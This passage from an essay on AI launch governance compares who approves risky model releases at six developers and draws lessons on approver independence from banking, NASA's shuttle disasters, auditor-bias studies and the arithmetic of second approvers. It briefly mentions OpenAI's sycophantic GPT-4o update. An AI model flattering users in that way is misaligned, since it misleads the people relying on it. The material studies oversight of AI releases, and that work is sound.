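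A model that has reached none of the levels automatically counts as acceptable and needs no special approval under the framework, though the Launch Review forum presumably still considers its release. Google doesn't identify who decides that a model falls just below a level. It describes the tests, the alert thresholds and the involvement of internal and external experts "as needed", but refers to whoever makes the final judgement only as "we".

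Under Google's framework, a model that has reached a critical level normally needs a recommended standard of security to protect its weights from theft. Google can treat this condition as met if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't call for an especially senior approver for this decision, even though publication can't be undone.

Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. Google doesn't specify whether those bodies can reject it or whether they include the board.

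### Executives at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft sorts a model's dangerous abilities into four levels, from low to critical. In the excerpts that METR reproduces, a model poses a high risk if it meaningfully helps an expert with a new biological or chemical threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, as first published in February 2025, the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation and make the final decision. The recommendation must include an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

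This is a fairly complete procedure by the standards of the industry. A reader can tell that staff recommend and executives decide, and roughly what the recommendation must prove. It is harder to tell how many officers have to agree, or how junior a delegate may be. (The review board that Microsoft set up with OpenAI is a separate arrangement.)

Meta published its framework the same month and gave the decision to what it called a leadership team. The team must approve a release before launch, and it can also ask for more testing or demand more safeguards. Meta didn't name the team's members, so they could include the head of the product, who would then be judging a launch that he or she sponsors. The team may also work by consensus, in which case a single doubtful member may be able to hold up a release.

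According to METR, Meta's risk thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model that only matches what people can already do with other tools might therefore stay below the threshold. METR also reports that Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and no safeguard can reduce the risk.

Amazon's framework of early 2025 has evaluators report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer, and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to launch the model. The vice-president has a much stronger interest in the launch than the security chief, so it would help to know whether the security chief can refuse alone. METR lists Amazon among the nine companies with conditions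 for stopping deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for stopping development, so Amazon's framework gives executives more to decide at deployment than during development.

All three companies may have revised these procedures since. Little is public about how any of them has used its power to refuse a launch, and a phrase such as "senior leadership" could refer to a committee that reviews each launch rigorously or to a few executives who exchange quick messages.

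### The answers side by side

The table compares the frameworks on the six questions. A dash means there is no confirmed answer. The rows for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are based on the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Company | Who assigns the risk tier | Who recommends | Who decides | Whose refusal stands | What the board does | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate; the board's safety committee can reportedly halt a release | Can reverse decisions | Launch needs the chief executive's approval, but he need not wait for the advisory group |
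| Anthropic | Internal experts assess; chief executive and RSO approve the assessment | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Either of them, on the natural reading; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Learns of approved reports; approves changes to the policy | Waits for the chief executive and the RSO; waits for the board and the Trust only in the special case |
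| Google DeepMind | Unnamed, with expert advice as needed | Staff who prepare the risk assessment or safety case | "Appropriate governance function" | The same function | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review framework updates | Launch waits |
| Microsoft | — | Staff, with a written case | Executive officers or delegates | The same officers | — | Launch needs their approval |
| Meta | — | — | Leadership team | The same team | — | Launch needs its approval |
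| Amazon | Evaluators report results above a threshold | — | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | — | Launch needs a "go" |

All six companies assess their own models, and someone in the company must approve the launch. Five of the companies identify their approvers, all of whom are executives. OpenAI's board and its safety committee may be able to intervene, but management doesn't have to ask either of them first.

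None of these developers has published a matrix like the one for Calder, in which a more dangerous model goes to a more senior approver. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the same approvers at every level of capability and require more safeguards or analysis instead. Google's escalation procedures may work differently, but it hasn't described them. At Anthropic, a decision goes to the board only when management argues that the company's rivals are worse, however capable the model is. This rule is unusual, but it makes sense to have people further from the competition examine the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to find convincing.

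The other companies treat the same argument differently. Suppose each company has a model that could help with a serious cyberattack, and a competitor has already released an equally capable one with poor safeguards. (Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cyberattacks, but the example ignores this.) Only Anthropic would need approval from outside management, because its board and the Trust have to approve the launch if the competitor's model is a major part of the case for it. At Google, staff can count the competitor's model as one factor among several in the ordinary assessment, and the usual approver decides. OpenAI's chief executive could adjust the company's requirements, provided that the overall risk doesn't rise. At Meta, the model might never reach the threshold, because it doesn't enable anything unique, and then nobody would have to weigh the argument.

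OpenAI and Anthropic also differ clearly in the number of signatures they require. OpenAI requires one, and the signer can delegate the decision, while Anthropic requires two. A second signature adds little if the second signer depends on the first for a job, a budget or a bonus, but it adds a good deal if that person can refuse without being fired.

The companies that publish the least about their procedures may not have the weakest ones. Google's forum could be stricter than Anthropic's two officials, and Anthropic draws criticism partly because it publishes enough detail for critics to find the gaps. But when a company names an approver, people can later ask that person why a launch went ahead, whereas a company that names only an "appropriate" function can decide after the launch which function that was.

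## What makes an approver independent

An approver is independent if the sponsors of a launch cannot punish, replace or ignore her when she refuses it. A job title or a required signature, such as that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is weak evidence of independence.

### Seven things to check

An approver's independence depends first on who can appoint and remove her. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, the possibility of dismissal will usually be enough to influence her decisions. A short renewable term has much the same effect. Nobody should hold the post for life, though, because some approvers will turn out to be incompetent or obstructive. A sensible compromise is a single term of several years. Only the board should be able to end it early, by a recorded vote with reasons, and never while a launch the approver has refused is still in dispute.

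An approver's pay should not depend on the launch. A bonus for meeting release dates creates an obvious conflict, but owning company shares can create a larger one, because a successful launch may raise their price.

An approver's reporting line determines who assesses her work and usually who sets her budget. If the head of product does either, he can weaken her reviews without mentioning a particular launch, for example by leaving two vacancies on her team unfilled.

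The approver also needs the raw test results and transcripts, and the freedom to question the people who ran the tests, because a summary reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, a one-page summary of the test scores and user trials would have looked reassuring, and could easily have left out the testers' unease. Access is of little use without staff and time. An approver can do a real review with two analysts and ten working days, but not if a 200-page report arrives on Thursday evening for a decision on Friday.

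An approver who loses an argument with management should be able to take it directly to the board. A regular private meeting with the directors works better than a right to request one, because a request can look like an accusation.

The approver's refusal must also be binding. Otherwise she is only a well-protected adviser, even if the company meets the other six conditions. If somebody can override her, the rules should name that person and require him to give the board his reasons in writing.

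Being independent in one respect doesn't make up for lacking independence in another. A director whom management cannot dismiss may still be voting on a summary that management wrote. An engineer who has read every transcript may still need the chief executive's goodwill to keep her job.

### Expertise, neutrality and outsiders

Independence and expertise are different, though easily confused. A launch decision needs both, but they can come from different people. For example, a retired judge may be fearless but know nothing about biology, while the scientist who designed the biology tests may depend on the product team for her next promotion.

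An approver is independent if nobody can punish them for refusing a launch, even if they aren't neutral. A head of safety who has spent ten years warning about AI and starts every review expecting trouble can still be independent. Her bias could cause unnecessary delays, which the company can limit by requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal. A neutral reviewer isn't independent if the head of product decides each year whether to renew their contract.

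External approvers can also lack independence. A testing firm that earns half its income from one developer has a strong reason to keep that developer happy. An employee whom only the board can dismiss may feel freer than that firm to refuse approval.

### Effective challenge at banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default, and a bad estimate can be very expensive. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on checking these models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in its letter to banks that year that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

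The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a version of the same text for banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, explains each element. On incentives, the people who validate a model should generally have no part in building or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. A bank can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowing the line of business as well as the mathematics. For influence, reviewers need explicit authority to challenge the developers and report their findings to more senior managers, and their manager must be senior enough to get problems fixed. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them.

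The regulators treated independence as a means to good reviews. They allowed developers to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party examined that work critically and did additional validation of its own. This arrangement would suit AI, because the people who trained a model often know best how to break it. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but in their guidance the regulators judged it "by actions and outcomes", such as a record of models the bank had changed because of a review.

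The FDIC text also warns that users challenge a model's results unevenly, because people seldom question a result that favours them. Likewise, a product team will examine a test result more closely if it blocks the launch than if it allows it.

The three federal banking agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists both the 2011 text and the FDIC's version among the documents they rescinded. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but now describes it as the work of people with expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change.

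In the revised text, the agencies say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises risk management. That is true, but outsiders can examine a company's structure before anything goes wrong, whereas they usually learn about its rigour afterwards. The older text allowed banks to use a model before validation was complete where validation wasn't feasible, for example because data were scarce. The new text gives "an urgent business need" as a possible reason for early use, provided that the bank considers suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. An AI company competing to launch first can nearly always claim such a need.

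The revised guidance is also a limited precedent, because banks face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Banks have another advantage over AI developers, because they can compare a model's forecasts with actual losses and learn which reviewers were right, while an approver who stops an AI launch may never learn whether the decision was correct.

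### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage, but shuttle managers refused the request, so the engineers had to prove the danger without images that could have shown it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes safety staff as largely silent at the relevant meetings, even though NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board attributed this silence to their lack of capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme. The programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and any exceptions to them, and it provided most of the money for the people who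 were supposed to check its work.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission called for an independent safety office at NASA. NASA created one at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and that work still depended on other programmes for funding. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and a review team found in 1999 that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002, a task force concluded that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission.

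The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would verify launch readiness, decide what counted as an anomaly, and be the only body able to grant exceptions to technical standards. Exceptions had become routine at NASA, which had granted them for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew. More than a third of those exceptions had not been reviewed in ten years. Managers had also come to regard foam strikes as normal and no longer treated them as a reason to delay a flight. A veto on launch day would have done little about that. An AI developer should therefore give someone other than the launch's sponsors the power to grant exceptions and classify incidents, as well as the power to veto the launch.

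By December 2023, NASA had technical authorities for engineering, safety and health that it appointed and funded separately from its programmes (NASA, 2023). Before a manager could take a safety risk, these authorities had to formally agree that it was acceptable, and the manager and the people whose lives it endangered had to accept it personally. An AI developer can't get consent from everyone its model might harm, so it has to rely more on the other approvers.

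Anyone who disagreed with a decision could record a formal dissent and appeal it level by level up to NASA's administrator. An official who rejected the dissent had to explain why to the dissenter and to those higher up.

These technical authorities are independent of programme managers but not of NASA's top leadership. The associate administrator oversees both the programmes and the technical authorities, so one person can end up settling a disagreement between them. That may be tolerable when most of the pressure to launch comes from below. At an AI company, the chief executive is often the launch's most powerful sponsor, so the two reporting lines should meet only at the board.

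Separate funding and appointments also have to be maintained. NASA announced in February 2026 that its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had named technical authority among the issues behind the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel said technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. The panel was also concerned about leadership changes, staff departures and uncertain budgets.

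That same month, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, presented the findings on the troubled crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. The Space Review quotes him as saying that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and had put the crew at risk. His remark didn't blame the technical authorities, who may have argued for caution. But NASA had its formal checks in place before the 2024 flight, and they evidently did not keep that advocacy within bounds.

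### Four positions at AI developers

The table applies the seven checks to four positions that already exist in some form. OpenAI has a safety group and a committee of directors, and Anthropic has a safety officer and a trust. The entries describe the usual form of each position, which a company can improve on.

| What to check | Safety group chosen by the chief executive | Safety officer inside management | Committee of outside directors | Trust that elects directors |
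|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes | Chief executive | Usually the chief executive | Board or shareholders | Depends on the trust's own rules |
| Pay and shares | Salary and often shares | Salary and often shares | Fees, sometimes shares | Ideally a fixed fee and no shares |
| Reports to | Chief executive | Chief executive | Full board | Nobody in management |
| Raw evidence | Usually | Yes | Only on request | Seldom |
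| Staff and time | Company testers; members have other duties | Own team | A few days a month, often no staff | Similar or less |
| Route to the board | Through the chief executive unless the rules provide another | The same | Members sit on it | Elects some of its members |
| Refusal stands | No, if the group only advises | Yes, if both signatures are compulsory and final | Yes, if the committee has a veto and hears in time | Not usually for a single launch |

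The approvers closest to the evidence depend most on the chief executive, while the directors, whom he can't dismiss, see the least of it, so each role needs different safeguards. The safety group needs members whom the chief executive can't quietly remove, and a right to send its written view to the board. Only the board should be able to end the safety officer's contract or set the officer's pay. The directors need notice of launches and a budget for advice.

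A trust works too slowly to intervene in a launch. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that a dangerous model will come out on Friday. They can complain to the directors, but they may have to wait months to elect a new one. The trust is more useful as protection for the other approvers. If the trustees choose most of the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the safety officer who must sign off on every launch, the chief executive controls none of these appointments. The trustees would still need a way to find out if the directors had stopped paying attention, and they get most of their information from the company.

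### A director with no technical staff

Suppose Calder, the invented developer with the four-level matrix, has a retired judge on its safety committee. She owns no shares, management can't remove her, and the committee's refusal is final. But she has no staff, and she can spare only two days to read a 150-page safety case before the vote.

An outside approver without technical training cannot repeat the biology tests, but she can ask what result would have led the review group to recommend against the launch, what the group ran out of time to test, and whether she may speak privately to the member who disagreed. An employee might hesitate to ask these questions.

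She can also read some of the evidence herself. Suppose the model gives plainly reckless advice in 1% of ordinary conversations. If she reads 100 transcripts chosen at random, her chance of finding at least one example is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 transcripts, it is about 95%. At two minutes each, reading 300 would take her ten hours.

This method catches only faults that are fairly common and that a layperson can recognise. Laboratory instructions with one dangerous step would look much like harmless ones to her, and a random sample of ordinary conversations would hardly ever include a skilled attack. For those dangers, she needs an expert who doesn't work for management. The committee should have its own budget to hire one, and the expert should be able to get the test records without going through the product team. Until Calder provides both the budget and the access, she can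 reasonably withhold approval for the riskiest models.

### A safety head with shares before a public offering

Suppose that Calder plans to sell shares to the public in three months, and that its head of safety holds shares worth $20 million at the expected price. A new model is due before the sale, and she has doubts about it. If she refuses to approve it, the share price will be 10% lower, which costs her $2 million, or five times her $400,000 salary. If she approves it and the model causes a disaster, the price will fall by half and she will lose $10 million. If she considers only her own money, she should approve unless the chance of a disaster is above 20%, which is far too high a threshold for a model that could kill people.

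More generally, the threshold is *d*/*L*, where *d* is the percentage fall in the share price from a delay and *L* is the percentage fall from a disaster. The size of her holding cancels out, but it still matters because a person can ignore $2,000 more easily than $2 million. She may well be honest enough to ignore either amount, but her colleagues can't be sure of that.

When she can sell also matters. If she could sell everything at the offering and the disaster came a year later, it would cost her nothing. If she had to keep the shares for four years, a short delay would probably have little effect on the price by then. If the delay lowered that later price by only 1% and a disaster still halved it, her threshold would fall to 2%. A long holding period can therefore make shares much less of a problem, but it gives her no reason to count public harm that doesn't affect the share price.

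Calder could buy her shares at a fixed price before anyone sets the launch date, and pay her in cash from then on. This is the cleanest solution, but it is expensive, and she might resent missing a later rise in the price. The company would do better to make it a condition of the job from the start. It could instead ask her to step aside for this launch, but it would lose the judgement of someone who knows the model well, and her deputy probably holds shares too. With the offering three months away, the most practical course is to have her write the recommendation and give directors without shares the veto.

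### Internal audit and ethics boards

Some researchers want AI developers to adopt the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, formerly called the three lines of defence. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) describes a version in which one department develops and operates the AI system, a risk management department acts as a check on it, and an internal audit department independently examines how both are managed.

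Under this arrangement, the risk managers are the natural choice to hold a veto. The auditors should stay out of launch decisions, because otherwise they would be auditing their own decisions. They could instead check ten past launches to see whether the approvers saw the raw results, how much time they had, and whether anyone overrode a refusal. The Federal Reserve draws a similar boundary for banks, where internal audit generally assesses whether model risk management is rigorous and doesn't repeat the validation.

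*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that internal auditors are less biased because they are organisationally independent of senior management. Auditors might conclude that a company's whole method of evaluating risk is flawed, which the safety team that designed it could be slow to notice. The paper also warns that companies often implement the three lines model poorly and let responsibilities blur. AI developers seem especially prone to this. The same safety researchers may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test the refusals and then advise on the launch, so they are partly judging their own work.

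*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) found that most big technology companies had internal auditors who often neglected AI's risks to society, while medium-sized research laboratories usually had no internal auditors. It recommended that the companies "bring AI to internal audit" and that the laboratories introduce internal audit. Several laboratories have grown enormously since, so its description of them may be out of date. The paper also called AI auditing a profession in its infancy. This matters because an auditor who can't understand a safety evaluation will mostly check that the forms are complete.

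A developer could also give binding powers to an ethics board, a panel of outsiders that usually only advises. The 2002 shuttle task force proposed a suitable design, in which a launch would need three "keys", held separately by NASA, its contractor and an independent safety function. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to shut down launch preparations. For its most dangerous models, an AI developer could give one key each to the chief executive, the safety officer and the ethics board.

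A developer's promise to obey its ethics board means little if the developer can dissolve the board at any time. The developer would have to write the board's powers into its corporate charter or into a contract that an outsider can enforce. Its directors might object that they would still be legally responsible for the company while part-time outsiders could block its products. Requiring the board's approval only for launches in the highest risk tier would partly answer this objection, because the directors would keep full control of every other launch. The board would also need its own experts, or it would be in the same position as the judge at Calder.

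## Does an independent approver improve launch decisions?

The argument for letting an independent person refuse a risky launch has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who sponsor a launch gain from it and bear little of the harm if it goes wrong.
2. This bends their reading of uncertain evidence, often without their noticing.
3. An approver who depends on the sponsors tends to give way to them.
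4. So when the risk is high, someone who does not depend on the sponsors must be able to refuse.

Independence alone does not guarantee better launch decisions, because an independent approver can still judge badly. If she blocks good launches and approves dangerous ones, the company would be better off without her. Nobody seems to have compared similar AI launches with and without an independent approver, so most of the evidence comes from accounting, pollution control, medicine and spaceflight.

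### What a stake in the launch does to judgement

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Calder loses some customers and perhaps a lawsuit, but the patients may lose far more, and they had no share in the profits. The mismatch is smaller when the harm falls on paying customers, who notice it and complain. For example, OpenAI began restoring the old version of GPT-4o four days after it started rolling out a sycophantic one. Sponsors therefore escape the consequences most easily when the harm is severe and falls on strangers, which is the kind of harm the higher risk tiers exist for.

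The argument holds even if the sponsors are honest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge. If the paper is right, a head of product can sincerely report that the test results look fine, and asking him to be honest will not help.

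Experiments support using an independent approver. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five short cases about doubtful accounts that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

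That difference is modest, and the auditors' own figures for what the accounts should have shown did not differ reliably between the groups. But a client with a real contract would probably have had more influence. The cases were hypothetical, so no client could reward or punish the auditors. The consent form also revealed the study's topic by including the words "Auditor independence and bias". And the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, so they had good reason to be strict.

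In a second experiment, volunteers in groups of four played the buyer and seller of an invented company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Since bias could only lose them the bonus, the advisers had apparently come to believe what they had been arguing. The sellers' advisers thought bias had shifted their estimates by about $0.9 million and the buyers' advisers by $0.1 million, which explains very little of the gap of nearly $8 million.

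Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gain, and some the prospect of more work from the client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. With only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed an effect, so it does not show that bonuses are harmless, but it does suggest that removing them is not enough. A safety officer on a fixed salary who spends two months helping the product team make its case is in much the same position. She should be able to question the people preparing a launch without helping them prepare it.

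Companies often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosure may even increase bias, partly because advisers who have admitted a conflict feel entitled to give slanted advice (abstract in Decision Science News). Requiring an approver to declare her shares in the company would therefore be a poor substitute for choosing an approver who owns none.

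### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, took detailed testimony on how NASA had decided to launch. Its report is the best-documented account of an approver yielding to pressure.

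Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had to certify that they were ready to fly. On the afternoon before the launch, its engineers learned that the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). They worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, because the rubber hardens in the cold. On the coldest previous flight, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past one of the seals and left soot behind it. That evening, Thiokol held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

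The evidence was uncertain because soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the used boosters, said the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice, which it used for part of the evening.

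Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves, and took about 30. Two engineers, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about eleven o'clock, Thiokol recommended the launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

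Lund later explained that he was used to proving to Marshall that the boosters were ready. That night he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he could not. He noticed the reversal only several days later. It decided the outcome because the evidence was too weak to show whether the seals would hold or fail. Under the usual burden of proof, the same evidence of soot from the two flights would have stopped the launch.

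The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's comments had made much difference to him. He said the managers had given new weight to earlier tests in which damaged O-rings still sealed. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Testimony given after a disaster is weak evidence of motives, but the sequence of events is much better established. Thiokol refused to approve the launch, Marshall objected strongly, and Thiokol changed its answer within the hour without running any new tests.

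Challenger shows that the power to refuse a launch may do little good when whoever holds it needs the other side's business. One disaster cannot show how often this happens, because there were no hearings about the times a contractor gave way and the flight was fine, or held firm and the launch was delayed by a day.

It also complicates the case for independence, because some officials above Marshall probably would have refused to launch. NASA's readiness reviews had four levels, from the contractors to the associate administrator at headquarters. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's advice. But Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, confirmed that he had decided not to pass Thiokol's concern up to the next level. Late that evening, Mulloy telephoned the head of the shuttle programme about the booster recovery ships but did not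 mention the seals. He had also waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row, and the top officials did not know the constraint existed.

General Kutyna, a member of the Commission, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told Reinartz and the director of the Marshall center, but conceded that such a decision would normally go on to two more senior officials. When the chairman asked why he had not told the head of the shuttle programme, Mulloy said that the seal issue was one for his own level and had been resolved. A developer that gives its board a veto but lets the product side decide which problems reach the board relies on the same kind of judgement.

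### Auditors whom the client cannot choose

Accidents and laboratory games do not settle whether independence helps in ordinary work. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to an answer. The state requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, and audits often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

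*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. These plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Inspectors made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat visits.

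At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. Auditors at the plants under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants under the new system then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

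This is good evidence that dependence on a client distorts what an approver reports, and that changing the dependence can reduce the distortion. It is weaker evidence for any particular reform, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures together and could not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat visits, the higher fee or the accuracy bonus. An AI developer could copy the assignment and the fixed fee fairly easily. The checks are harder to copy. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but if no catastrophe happens, there is no similar measurement to show whether an approver judged the risk correctly. The developer could at least pay another team to repeat a random sample of the safety tests.

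### The arithmetic of a second approver

Even good approvers make mistakes, so adding another approver also adds another source of error. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examine how errors combine in organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. They call an organisation a hierarchy if a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy if any one decision-maker can approve it.

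Suppose that each approver passes 30% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to measure. If a model needs two approvals and the approvers' errors are unrelated, an unsafe model has a 9% chance of getting through (0.3 × 0.3), and a safe one has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9).

| Arrangement | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed |
|---|---|---|
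| One approver | 30% | 90% |
| Two approvals needed, unrelated errors | 9% | 81% |
| Two approvals needed, second approver copies the first half the time | 19.5% | 85.5% |
| Two approvals needed, second approver always copies | 30% | 90% |
| Either of two approvers is enough | 51% | 99% |

The second approver sees only models that the first has passed, so copying the first decision always means saying yes. If she copies half the time, the pair pass 19.5% of unsafe models rather than 9%, and the company loses half of the improvement in safety. If she always copies, the company pays for two reviews and gains nothing from the second. The last row describes a company that lets a sponsor take a refused launch to another approver, which makes it less safe with two approvers than with one.

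Whether a second approver is worth having depends on how many candidates are unsafe and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate models are unsafe. One approver lets through 15 of these and wrongly refuses 95 safe models. Two independent approvers let through 4.5 unsafe models on average and wrongly refuse 180.5 safe ones. The second approver therefore prevents 10.5 bad launches but adds 85.5 wrong refusals, and is worth having only if a bad launch does more than 85.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 8.1, times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

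In general, if a share *u* of candidates is unsafe, and each approver passes unsafe models with probability *a* and safe ones with probability *b*, the second approver pays when the ratio of the two costs exceeds

(1 − *u*)*b*(1 − *b*) / [*ua*(1 − *a*)].

If a wrong refusal costs $10 million in lost sales, adding a second approver is worthwhile when a bad launch costs more than about $81 million. A bad minor update that Calder can undo within an hour would cost far less than that, while a bad launch of a model that could help someone spread a disease would cost far more. The share of unsafe candidates is probably also higher in the higher tiers, which lowers the threshold. If 20% of candidates are unsafe, a bad launch has to cost only 1.7 times as much as a wrong refusal to justify the second approver, compared with 85 times as much if 0.5% are unsafe. Both effects favour requiring a second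 independent approver for the most dangerous models but not for routine ones.

Review also costs money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh the benefit of evaluating projects more thoroughly against that cost. A second approver who copies the first approver half the time prevents half as many bad launches and causes half as many wrong refusals. The figure of 8.1 therefore stays the same, but the company pays her full salary for half the effect.

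Of the 1,000 candidates in the model, 870 reach the approver, and 15 of those are unsafe. She refuses 96, but only about 11 of her refusals are correct. Colleagues who notice that nearly nine in ten of her refusals stopped a safe model may conclude that she is obstructive, even though she is doing what the company needs if bad launches are costly enough. If the sponsors could replace her, they would not keep her for long with this record.

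The model understates the benefit of the second approver because it includes only final refusals. In practice, a company can usually fix or retest a refused AI model and submit it again, so a wrong refusal delays the launch by weeks rather than eliminating its whole value.

The assumption that the approvers make unrelated errors is more doubtful. IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text* reprints the conclusions of Westbrook and colleagues, who observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but rarely did so independently. Often the first nurse told the second something that could influence her answer, and these checks led to no fewer errors than a check by one nurse. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* similarly warns that a completed record does not mean that the second nurse checked independently.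 Two signatures on a launch form likewise do not show that the second approver reviewed the launch independently.

If NASA's four levels of review had each been as good as the hypothetical approver, and their errors had been unrelated, they would have passed fewer than 1% of unsafe flights. But the papers sent to the higher levels for the Challenger launch did not mention the seals, so those levels could only repeat the mistake made below. A second approver who works from the first one's summary will likewise repeat the first one's mistakes. She should choose a test or two for someone else to rerun, and write down her view before she learns what the first approver decided.

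### Objections to an independent veto

The most practical objection is that outsiders know less. They often can't tell an alarming result from a quirk of the test, as someone who has worked with the model for months can. Suppose the second approver passes 60% of unsafe models and only 80% of safe ones. Among the same 1,000 candidates, she prevents six bad launches and wrongly refuses 171 safe ones, so her review is justified only if a bad launch does at least 28.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A company that appoints an eminent outsider with no staff will probably get poor decisions.

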